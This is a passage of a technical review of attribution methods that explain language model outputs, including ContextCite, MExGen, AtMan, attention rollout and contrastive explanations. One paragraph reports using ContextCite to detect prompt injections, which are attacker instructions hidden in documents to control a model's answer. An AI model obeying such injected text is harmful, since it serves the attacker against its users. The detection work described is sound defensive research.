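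Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for summarizing news. They compared it with deleting one sentence at a time, attention weights, gradients, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted which random deletions would have larger effects.

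With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives. It can't beat deleting one sentence at a time at finding the sentence whose removal matters most, because single deletions measure that effect directly. However, single deletions require running the model once for every sentence. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama but did much worse with Phi.

The paper's definitions start from an entire response, but its experiments split each response into sentences, explain each sentence separately and average the results. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method explains whole completions. LASSO works well with few runs because a single statement tends to depend on only a handful of sentences in the context. A summary of several sentences probably depends on more of the context, so a map for the whole summary may need more runs. Adding up the sentence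 maps wouldn't produce that map, because neither the conversion in step 3 nor LASSO's penalty preserves sums.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used whole responses to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A map for the whole response suits this task because a successful attack changes most of what the model writes, and filler words are unlikely to hide its effect. The task is also easier than explaining an ordinary answer that draws on several sources.

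### MExGen

AtMan and ContextCite both need the probability of a fixed text, but some commercial services return only text. MExGen, introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, can work with text alone. It changes the prompt, has the model generate a new answer, and uses a function called a scalarizer to score how similar the new answer is to the original.

In an example from the paper's diagram, the context says that Beyoncé is a singer, was born and raised in Houston, and rose to fame in the late 1990s. When asked where she was born, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston".

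| Change to the context | New answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part about her fame | She was born and raised in Houston | 1.0 |
| Also remove "and raised" | She was born in Houston | 0.4 |
| Keep only the sentence about her profession | Not in the context | 0.01 |

The completion is no longer fixed, so a change to an early word can affect the words after it. If the model samples, the answer may change even when the prompt doesn't. A similarity of 0.4 seems low for an answer that is still correct. The explanation accounts for both the wording of the completion and the fact it conveys, and the balance between them depends on the scalarizer.

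The paper compares six scalarizers. One uses the average log-probability of the original completion, so it needs access to the model's probabilities. The other five need only text. One of these, called BERT after the language model it uses, compares the embeddings of the original and new completions. Another, called BART, measures how likely a separate model would be to produce the original completion from the new one.

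To reduce the number of model runs, MExGen first scores whole sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It can compute the scores by removing one part at a time, by using a local version of Shapley values called L-SHAP, or by using C-LIME, which fits a linear formula much as ContextCite does. C-LIME removes only a few parts at once, so its altered prompts stay closer to the original than those of ContextCite, which removes half the context on average.

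The choice of scalarizer clearly affects how the parts of the input are ranked. With a small summarization model, the rank correlations between the log-probability scalarizer and the text-only ones were between 0.43 and 0.58, compared with 0.68 to 0.95 among the text-only scalarizers. The paper recommends log-probabilities when they are available, because maps based on them did well even when the test measured the change in the output another way.

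In the automated evaluation, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. They scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the method finds more influential parts. All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, a Shapley method from a widely used software library, on seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. The largest gap was for Llama 3 on question answering, where the L-SHAP version of MExGen scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. The version that removes one part at a time was never more than 2.5 points behind the best version, so the more elaborate algorithms added little.

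The researchers also asked two models to rank the parts of the input themselves. IBM's Granite 3.3 ranked the parts of articles it had summarized in one sentence and scored 9.5, about half of the 19.0 that MExGen reached with log-probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came close to MExGen on a second dataset. It scored 13.5, the same as removing one part at a time and slightly less than C-LIME's 14.1.

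In the human evaluation, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company looked at maps for summaries of ten news articles. When asked which scalarizer better explained how the model generated the summary, 57% chose BERT and 35% chose log-probabilities. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two performed about equally well in the automated tests.

The paper takes the first result to mean that in some cases there may be no loss in having only text access. This is a weak argument, because the participants could judge only which map looked more plausible, not what drove the model. The paper lists this among its limitations. In the automated test that measured the fall in log-probability on the same model and dataset, the log-probability scalarizer did better than BERT.

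## In what sense is an explanation of the completion global?

AtMan, ContextCite and MExGen all explain a completion with a map for one prompt and one response. Most researchers would call such a map local, but Deiseroth and colleagues call it "global". A reader who sees "global" and "general focus" may mistake a map of one response for a finding about the model.

### Three meanings of "global"

"Local" and "global" usually describe how many inputs an explanation covers. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a local explanation as an account of how a model makes a prediction for one specific input, and a global explanation as an account of how the model works overall. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a local explanation holds near one input or a group of inputs, and a global one holds for every valid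 input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still makes much the same distinction.

*Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* treats a completion as a single prediction, even if it runs to hundreds of words. It classes any explanation of "a single generation" as instance-level and gives feature attribution as the simplest kind. By contrast, its model-level methods include probing, which tests what information a network's internal vectors carry.

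In their review of earlier work, Deiseroth and colleagues instead use "local" for relevance that depends on a specific target, as in Integrated Gradients, and "global" for relevance that depends only on the model's overall behaviour. They call the global kind class-agnostic. A class-agnostic map is computed without reference to any target, for example from attention weights alone.

Other researchers use "local" and "global" to describe how much of the network a method takes into account. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, call a method local if it uses a single layer, such as the attention weights of the top layer, and global if it follows information through many layers. Integrated Gradients is global in this sense but local in AtMan's sense. AtMan is global in this sense whatever the target, because it changes the attention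 scores in every layer.

The number of layers an explanation covers makes a practical difference. Ferreira and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier to give high attribution scores to words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label. They measured agreement with the marked words on a scale where 100 is perfect and random scores get about 50. Training on top-layer attention raised its agreement from 35.6 to 78.6. Two methods that cover the whole network changed much less, one from 59.0 to 64.5 and the other from 58.5 to 58.4. Training had apparently changed the classifier's top layer, but the classifier still relied on much the same words.

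The researchers then combined attention across all layers into a map and forced it to match the marked words closely. This time the other two methods' scores rose to 87.9 and 76.9, but the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

### The source of "general focus"

Deiseroth and colleagues cite *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020), which covers explanation methods for classifiers and regression models, for the phrase "general focus". Burkart and Huber write that global explanations describe "what a model focuses on in general", which is probably where the phrase comes from.

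The survey's formal definitions don't support AtMan's use of it, though. Burkart and Huber define an explanator as a function *e* that takes a model *b* and some data and returns an explanation. The AtMan paper uses the same function. The survey then distinguishes two cases:

$$\text{local: } e(b, (x, y)), \qquad \text{global: } e(b, \mathcal{D}').$$

A local explanation concerns a single input *x* and the model's prediction *y* for it, while a global explanation should be representative of a data set 𝒟′. An own-completion explanation takes one prompt and the text the model generated for it, so it is exactly a *local* explanation. A chosen-target explanation fits the local definition less well, because the analyst can pick a target the model would never write.

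Burkart and Huber add that a local explanation is valid only for its own input and doesn't generalize to the entire model. Some of their global explanations need no data, such as the weights of a linear regression, which apply to every input.

### Two separate questions

How many inputs an explanation covers and how much of the output it covers are independent questions, and all four combinations exist.

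| | One chosen target | Everything the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| **One prompt** | AtMan's scores for "fries" after "Ben likes to eat burgers and" | AtMan's scores for MAGMA's whole caption of one picture |
| **Many prompts** | The phrases that most strongly lead a detector to label texts as machine-written | How often an attacker's injected text is the most influential part of a document |

The surveys would call the bottom row global. But the map that the AtMan paper calls global belongs in the top right cell, because it covers one prompt and one whole output.

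This map isn't class-agnostic either. Its scores measure how much the loss on one particular text rises, and a different text would give different scores. If the model completes the burger prompt with "fries" and stops, the own-completion map is identical to the chosen-target map for "fries", so the same scores would be both local and global.

The map also doesn't show how the model treats other prompts, even similar ones. In Aleph Alpha's two examples, "French" supported the model's answer "cheese" but counted against its answer "pizza". Someone who thought the first map showed what the model focuses on in general would have expected "French" to support "pizza" too.

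AtMan's label still has some merit. The analyst no longer picks the target, which removes one way of steering the result. The map also covers the model's whole completion, up to the length limit, and a map for a ten-sentence summary is more general than a map for its fourth word.

AtMan's map can even be seen as covering several inputs. Each token of the completion is a separate prediction from a slightly different input (the prompt plus the tokens generated so far), and AtMan sums the maps for these predictions. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) describes a scope between local and global, in which an explanation covers a group of examples, such as a classifier's false positives. The steps of a completion could perhaps count as such a group. But they all share one prompt, so they are a very poor sample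 of what the model does in general. "Whole-response explanation" would be a more accurate name than "global explanation".

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is class-agnostic, and Deiseroth and colleagues cite it as an example of such a method. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position, using only the attention weights.

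For each layer, the method averages the weights over all heads to get a matrix *W*, arranged like AtMan's matrix *H*. To account for the skip connections, it mixes *W* equally with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for every position keeping what it has:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

It then multiplies the matrices of all *L* layers:

$$R = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

Each row of *R* adds up to one and shows how the credit for that position is divided among the input tokens.

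This calculation does not use any output. After "The key to the cabinets", rollout gives the same map whether the analyst is asking why the model predicted "is" or why it gave some probability to "are". But the attention weights depend on the prompt, so each map describes only one prompt. Rollout is therefore global in AtMan's sense and in Ferreira and colleagues' sense, but local in the surveys' sense.

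Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small network that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these ablation scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, they compared rollout with gradients, and the last-layer correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. A map computed without a target can come close to one computed for the correct answer, but it can also differ greatly from it.

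Both of these networks were encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole text. In a generative model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the first tokens. To see how strong the bias can be, take a text of three tokens, and suppose that every position spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see. Each layer then has the matrix

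$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row shows the credit for the last position after one layer, with equal shares for the first two tokens. After two layers, the shares of the three tokens are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After twelve layers, they are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, although no position gave the first token more attention than any other token it could attend to. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each position can attend to.

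To try rollout on generative models, Deiseroth and colleagues appended the target to the prompt and used only the rows for the target's positions. The resulting map depends on the target's wording, so it is no longer strictly class-agnostic, but it still doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to the target. At those positions, the target token is already part of the model's input, so the rows show how the model processes the target more than how it predicts it.

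The comparison used SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, and OpenImages, a set of labelled photographs. The precision figures below are the average percentage of a map's total score that falls on the labelled answer or object. The comparison also included the method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which follows attention through the layers as rollout does but uses gradients to make the map specific to a class.

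| Method | SQuAD | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Attention with gradients | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Attention rollout, adapted | 23.1 | 43.6 |

Rollout's result on photographs is worse than it looks, because the labelled objects cover 56% of the image on average, and a map that gave every patch the same score would therefore reach a precision of about 56%. Deiseroth and colleagues found that rollout put large scores on the last two patches, and they suspect the restriction to earlier positions causes this. But the bias that Abnar and Zuidema describe would favour the first patches, so the cause remains unclear.

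Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that rollout was meant for encoder classifiers, and they don't mention applying the recommended correction. Their results show that this adaptation explains a chosen target poorly. We learn little from them about whether a class-agnostic map could show a model's general focus, because both benchmarks score a map on how well it marks one particular answer or object.

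### Explaining behaviour over many prompts

"Global" usually refers to an explanation of a whole dataset, which requires many inputs, a way to match up their parts, and a rule for combining the scores. Matching is easy when the data come in a table. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) models the risk of death for 14,407 people using 79 features. Every person has the same features, so the score for one person's age can be compared with the score for another's.

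Lundberg and colleagues compute Shapley values for each person and then combine the results. The simplest way to combine them is to average their absolute values. If φ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(*k*)</sup> is the score of feature *j* for person *k*, the importance of the feature over *N* people is

$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left|\phi_j^{(k)}\right|.$$

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but the average can still hide large effects that are rare. A condition that adds 2 to the output for one person in a hundred gets an importance of 0.02, the same as a feature that adds 0.02 for everyone. Lundberg and colleagues kept the individual scores, so they could also identify rare risk factors with large effects. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes another alternative to averaging, SpRAy, which sorts individual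 maps into clusters to find patterns in a model's behaviour.

Lundberg and colleagues could explain whole datasets because they found a fast, exact way to compute Shapley values for models made of decision trees. Language models have no such method, so at 200 runs per explanation, explaining 14,407 prompts would take nearly three million runs.

Prompts are also harder to match up than rows of a table. The third word is "French" in one of the earlier examples and "to" in another, so averaging scores by position would be meaningless. Averaging by word isn't much better. The average score of "French" in Aleph Alpha's two examples is about 0.09, which makes the word look unimportant even though it had a strong effect both times.

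*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) combines scores by phrase to explain a detector of machine-written text. It collects the phrases in the training data that pushed the detector towards the label "AI" or towards "human", then uses statistics to find the most typical phrases for each label. It lists these phrases for the whole dataset and for separate dialogue acts (the functions of utterances, such as asking a question). It tests the lists by measuring how much perturbing the listed phrases affects the detector's predictions for individual utterances.

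The lists for separate dialogue acts did better in every setting. The phrases from the whole dataset were influential overall but often had little to do with the utterance in question. This suggests that Leiter and colleagues' middle scope may be more useful for language than a single list for all inputs. Explaining the detector is easier than explaining a generative model, because the detector has only two labels and the target can stay the same for every text.

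*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) averages rollout matrices over a dataset, so the result is global in all three senses. But its transformer predicts a single number from a fixed set of features, so nothing has to be matched up across examples and there is no target to choose. The paper also cautions that rollout tracks only what attention passes on, not exactly how the network's internal vectors change.

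For open-ended completions, parts of different prompts are easier to match by role than by wording. Cohen-Wang and colleagues matched by role when they counted how often ContextCite ranked injected text first. The count describes many responses, although each of their maps explains only one. They only had to check where the injected text ranked in each map, so they didn't need to match sentences across documents. Admoni and colleagues avoided the matching problem by comparing two maps of the same prompt and averaging the correlations over many prompts.

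Ranks and correlations also keep long completions from dominating the result, which could happen if AtMan's summed scores were simply averaged over many prompts.

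## What goes wrong when the analyst chooses the target?

An analyst who picks the target can ask about exactly the word of interest, which a map of a whole completion doesn't allow. But naming a target doesn't fully specify the question, because the result also depends on which alternatives the analyst has in mind, whether the score is a logit or a probability, and which wording stands for the answer. Attribution methods also produce a map even for a word the model would never write.

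### "Why this?" and "rather than what?"

Suppose a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Someone who asks why might want to know why it wrote "barking" rather than "bark", "crying", or "walking". The word "from" explains why it didn't write "bark", because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". "Dog" explains why it didn't write "crying", and "stop" explains why it didn't write "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

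The example comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), which worked mainly with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The paper found that ordinary attribution methods often give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That score is correct, but the analyst learns little from it about the choice between two verbs that both fit the grammar.

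Their contrastive explanations use two tokens, the target *a* and an alternative *b*, called the foil. One of their methods, erasure, replaces the embedding of token *i* with zeros and compares the effects on the two:

$$S_i^{*} = \big[q(a \mid x) - q(a \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(b \mid x) - q(b \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

Here *q* is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, and *x*<sub>¬*i*</sub> is the prompt without token *i*. With invented numbers for the dog:

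| Prompt token | Added to the logit of "barking" | Added to the logit of "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

"From" has the highest score if the target is "barking" alone. If the question is why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" has the highest score, because "from" supports both verbs almost equally.

AtMan can produce contrastive maps without changing the algorithm. For single-token targets, the analyst subtracts the map for "crying" from the map for "barking", and both maps come from the same runs. Finished Semantic Scope maps can't be added or subtracted, so the analyst instead replaces the target's vector *w*<sub>*a*</sub> with *w*<sub>*a*</sub> − *w*<sub>*b*</sub> before computing the map.

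Yin and Neubig first tested whether contrastive maps pick out the word that should matter grammatically. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", where the relevant word is "teenagers". They scored each sentence as one divided by the rank of the relevant word, so an average of 1 means that the relevant word always came first.

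Contrast improved the results overall. On sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", GPT-2's average rose from 0.47 to 0.79 with a gradient method and from 0.76 to 0.96 with erasure. But on sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", it fell from 0.98 to 0.51 with the gradient method and from 0.63 to 0.35 with erasure. In these sentences the relevant word, "this", comes directly before the prediction, so a method that favours the previous token identifies it even without contrast. When an adjective separated the two words, contrast helped again.

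In their user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate words, and guessed which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 answers. The model's prediction was wrong in half of the examples, so students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word.

| Map shown | Correct guesses | Maps rated useful |
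|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrastive maps raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. The improvement is small, especially since contrastive maps are designed to explain a choice between two words. For erasure, contrast increased the maps' perceived usefulness much more than their actual usefulness. It is also unclear where the improvement came from. Raw accuracy rose mostly where GPT-2 was wrong, but the effect was statistically significant only where GPT-2 was right.

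Another experiment in the paper gives a better argument for contrast. Yin and Neubig kept the target fixed, computed maps for thousands of foils and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. With "black" as the target, one group contained other colours and another contained words for nationality or race. An ordinary map for "black" therefore mixes the evidence for at least two choices.

Later work suggests that adding a foil doesn't fix a poor attribution method. In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), a small version of GPT-2 has to choose between "has" and "have" in a sentence whose subject is "report". All three of Yin and Neubig's contrastive methods failed to identify "report" as important, and their results differed from one another. Ferrando and colleagues instead measured how much each layer's attention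 step added to the difference between the two logits, and traced those amounts back to the input tokens. Their results matched the grammar more often than those of the gradient and erasure methods.

They also left out two of Yin and Neubig's sets of sentences, because many of the sentences have two words that could determine the verb. In "Many people have", the model could use either "many" or "people". A test that accepts only "people" would count a map that highlights "many" as wrong, even if the model had used that word.

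*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. The target was the first wrong token, and the foil was a token that would have corrected the mistake. Four other language models proposed the target, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if substituting it for the target led to a correct answer. They also required the target's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the model gave the target more than 2.7 times the foil's probability.

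They found suitable pairs for 41% of the mistakes in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% of those in coding, instruction following and tasks for AI agents. Even when there was a suitable pair, they conclude that contrastive attribution was informative in some cases but "not universally applicable". Their criteria were strict, and looser ones would have allowed more pairs. Still, the correct answer is a very natural foil, and for most of these mistakes a single pair of tokens did not capture the difference between the right and wrong answers.

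The best way to address this problem is to name the foil, as Yin and Neubig do. The analyst then has one more choice to make, but readers can see what it was. A reasonable foil could be a correct answer, the model's second choice or the word a user expected, and the maps for them may differ.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

The analyst must also decide which number to explain. A model's logit, log-probability and probability for "barking" all describe the same prediction, but explanations of them can rank the prompt tokens differently.

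In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen compared the three scores by applying Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. For each pair, he measured how similarly the two scores ranked the prompt tokens, with 1 meaning identical rankings, and how many of their top five tokens they shared.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
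| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The difference between the logit and the log-probability comes from the softmax. If *z*<sub>*v*</sub> is the logit of token *v*, the log-probability of the target *y* is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

Its gradient with respect to the embedding *e*<sub>*i*</sub> of a prompt token is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_i} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial e_i}.$$

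The first term is the gradient of the logit. The second is the average of the gradients of *all* the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If a prompt token raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so the two terms correctly cancel. Using the logit alone would still give that token a high score.

Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient can also be written as

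$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial e_i} = \sum_v p_v \left(\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_i} - \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial e_i}\right).$$

Each term in brackets contrasts the target with one other token. A log-probability therefore already has a kind of foil, which is every other token the model might have written, with the most likely ones counting most.

This changes the result for the dog. Suppose "barking" and "crying" are the only possible next words, each with a probability of 0.5, and the earlier numbers are gradient scores. "From" gets 2.0 − (0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.9) = 0.05, and "dog" gets 1.0 − (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45. "Dog" now comes first, although nobody named a foil. With a real vocabulary, the result depends on which other words are likely.

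Switching from log-probability to probability multiplies the gradient by *p*<sub>*y*</sub>. At any one point, this factor is the same for every prompt token, so it can't change their ranking. But *p*<sub>*y*</sub> changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so explaining the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the target is likely. This can change the ranking.

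The choice between probability and log-probability matters less for some other methods. When AtMan suppresses one token at a time and the target is a single token, both give the same ranking, because a lower probability always means a lower log-probability. The sizes of the scores still differ.

Nguyen's figures come from one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, and, for this comparison, one model. He also found that the method was numerically unreliable on that model, so some of the disagreement may be numerical error. Computing the same score twice, with different numbers of steps along the path, would show how much. The formulas show that the rankings can differ, but not that they will differ this much with other methods or models.

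For most purposes, the log-probability is a better choice than the logit, because it depends only on the model's actual predictions. In a contrastive explanation, the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. The sum over the vocabulary is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b.$$

### One answer, many wordings

A target is a string of tokens, but analysts usually care about what it means. If an analyst asks a model whether a reviewer liked a film, "Yes" and "Yeah" are the same answer, but they compete for probability. This problem is known as surface form competition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits the observation to Holtzman and colleagues (2021) and warns that attribution scores can then mix up several influences on a prediction, such as grammar and meaning.

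In this invented example, a prompt contains the sentence "The film was wonderful", a question about whether the reviewer liked it, and an instruction to answer formally. The table shows what happens when the analyst replaces one word.

| Prompt | p("Yes") | p("Yeah") | p("No") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "formally" replaced by "casually" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "wonderful" replaced by "bearable" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

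The word "formally" affects only the wording. The model says the reviewer liked the film with a probability of 0.70 whether or not the prompt asks for a formal answer. But the attribution scores, measured as falls in log-probability, depend on the target:

| Target | Score of "formally" | Score of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| "Yes" rather than "No" | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| "Yes" or "Yeah" | 0 | 0.69 |

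When the target is "Yes", the style instruction seems to matter more than the review. The Primer presents contrastive explanations as a way to deal with competing wordings, but contrasting "Yes" with "No" here leaves the score of "formally" at 1.10. This is because the contrast cancels influences that "Yes" and "No" share, while the competing wordings are "Yes" and "Yeah".

What does work is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings before taking the logarithm. For a set *Y* of strings with the same meaning, the loss becomes

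$$L^{Y}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x).$$

No string in the set should be the beginning of another, or the sum will count some completions twice. For single-token wordings, AtMan can compute the new scores from its existing runs. Longer answers are harder, because nobody can list every way of saying that the reviewer liked the film.

Another option is to give up the target. Liu and colleagues had a small Llama model translate Dante's *Inferno* and found that it often had several plausible ways to continue a difficult phrase. Explaining the logit of one next word would then mean explaining an arbitrary choice. Their Fisher Scope explains the whole next-token distribution, using the matrix

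$$F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W,$$

where the rows of *W* are the vectors *w*<sub>*y*</sub> for all the tokens and *p* is the list of their probabilities. This matrix shows how strongly the distribution responds when *h*, the final vector from which the model computes its logits, moves in a given direction. Fisher Scope finds the direction *u* with the strongest response and gives prompt token *i* the score ‖*u*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*<sub>*i*</sub>‖, the same formula as Semantic Scope with *u* in place of the target's vector.

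Liu and colleagues tested Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope by removing the tokens each method scored highest and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes by very little, even though only Semantic Scope was given the word that the test would measure. The researchers suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution also have the most effect on its likely words.

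Fisher Scope is therefore a reasonable choice when no particular word matters. But it doesn't solve the problem of competing wordings. A shift from "Yes" to "Yeah" changes the distribution a great deal, so "formally" could still get a high score. Because the map is the same for every target, it also can't show why the model gave one answer a higher probability than another.

### The first token and the written answer

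Analysts often choose a label such as "positive" or "B" and measure only its probability as the next token. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), which develops Shapley explanations for generated text, notes that many researchers treat language modelling as classifying the first token the model produces. This is convenient, but the model may begin its answer with another word and then give a different label.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has the options A and B, and the model gives these probabilities for the first token of its reply:

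| First token | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.06 | The reply ends |
| "B" | 0.04 | The reply ends |
| "The" | 0.90 | "correct answer is", then "B" with probability 0.80 or "A" with 0.20 |

Comparing "A" and "B" as the first token suggests that the model prefers A, but it would choose B in 76% of sampled replies (0.04 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.76). A map of why the model prefers "A" to "B" as its first token would therefore explain a preference for A, even though the model usually answers B.

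The format of the reply also affects the scores. Adding "Reply with one letter" to the prompt might raise the probability of "A" from 0.06 to 0.60 and that of "B" from 0.04 to 0.40. For the target "A", the instruction would get a score of 2.3, although it gives no information about which option is right. A contrast between "A" and "B" removes this effect, because the instruction makes both letters ten times as likely. The contrast doesn't remove the mismatch between the first token and the written answer.

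The analyst can avoid that disagreement by letting the model write its reply and explaining the label where it appears. With teacher forcing, this means adding "The correct answer is" to the prompt before scoring "B". This works well when the label follows a short, fixed phrase. If the model first writes several sentences of reasoning, those sentences may contain much of what determines the label, and a map of the prompt alone won't show it.

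To test whether a better token leads to a better answer, Tan and colleagues substituted the token and let the model continue. An analyst can do the same with "A" and "B" to check whether the choice of token decides the answer. If the model writes "A" and then corrects itself, a map for "A" explains very little about its final answer.

### Targets the model would not write

An attribution map doesn't show whether the model would ever write the target. If suppressing a token cuts the target's probability from 50% to 5%, which would often change what the model writes, the score is ln 10, or 2.3. A cut from one in 100,000 to one in a million gets the same score, even though it would almost never visibly change the output.

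This matters in one of the AtMan paper's examples. After asking about pay and location in the employment contract, Deiseroth and colleagues asked, "How many wheels does a bike have?" They set the target to "Two", though the contract has nothing to do with bicycles. They present the result as evidence that AtMan works on questions the text doesn't answer.

Every part of the contract could get a low score because the model answers "Two" from general knowledge, or because it would reply that the contract doesn't mention bicycles. In the second case, "Two" would be unlikely from the start, and suppressing a clause about wages might not change that. Deiseroth and colleagues don't report how likely "Two" was, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

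Aleph Alpha uses a similar test but explains answers the model actually gave. The prompt contains a sentence about Romulus and Remus founding Rome on April 21, 753 BC, and an instruction to answer from that context.

| Question | Model's answer | Score of the context | Score of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which country is Rome located? | Italy | −0.181 | 3.710 |
| In which month was Rome founded? | April | 0.85 | 2.205 |

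Suppressing the context makes "Italy" about 1.2 times as likely but cuts the probability of "April" to about 43% of its original value. Because the model wrote both answers, these scores describe something about its behaviour. It seems to have used the context for "April" but not for "Italy", as one would expect.

Aleph Alpha goes further and treats the low context score for "Italy" as a sign that it is a hallucination, and the higher score for "April" as a sign that it isn't. "Italy" is correct, though, and the company itself says the model took it from world knowledge. The map can help show where an answer came from, but not whether it is true.

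Liu and colleagues present the links in their political maps between "Columbia" and "liberal", and between "the South" and "conservative", as a sign of potential political bias. But the Semantic Scope scores behind these maps are unsigned, and they don't show how likely either prediction was.

A stronger test would report the probabilities of both "liberal" and "conservative" and use a signed method to explain why the model gave "liberal" the higher one. It would also check whether the probabilities change when "Columbia" is replaced with another university. If "liberal" became much less likely, the association would be real, whether or not it should be called a bias.

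Unlikely targets are still the right ones for some purposes. Liu and colleagues recommend Semantic Scope for analysing bias, which can appear in words that the model rarely writes. Suppose two prompts are identical except for a person's name, and the model gives "cleaner" as the person's job with probability 0.02% for one name and 0.1% for the other. An auditor who reads a few completions would probably never see the word, but in a million sampled completions for each name, it would appear about 200 times for the first and 1,000 times for the second.

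The same goes for a harmful instruction that a model gives once in 100,000 conversations, if the model has millions of users. Low probabilities also matter when software compares them directly, for example to rank job applicants by how likely the model is to call each one "qualified", even if the model never writes the word. Anyone who asks why a model failed to give the right answer is also asking about a target it didn't write.

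In all these cases, the auditor should report the target's probability along with the map. In the example with the names, the ratio is five to one but the difference is only 0.08 percentage points, and how much that difference matters depends on how people use the model. With greedy decoding, the model would not produce "cleaner" for either name if another word is more likely. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which would have the same effect.

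Auditors should also choose their targets before they look at the results. Someone who searches a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens will probably find a word whose map seems to show bias, even if the pattern is a coincidence.

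## How should the model's own earlier tokens be counted?

Even with a well-chosen target, the analyst has to decide how to treat the words the model wrote before it. Those words have become part of the model's input, so they can influence later text just as the prompt does. AtMan, ContextCite and Captum all use teacher forcing, which prevents a prompt word from affecting a later word of the completion by changing an earlier one.

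### Direct and total influence

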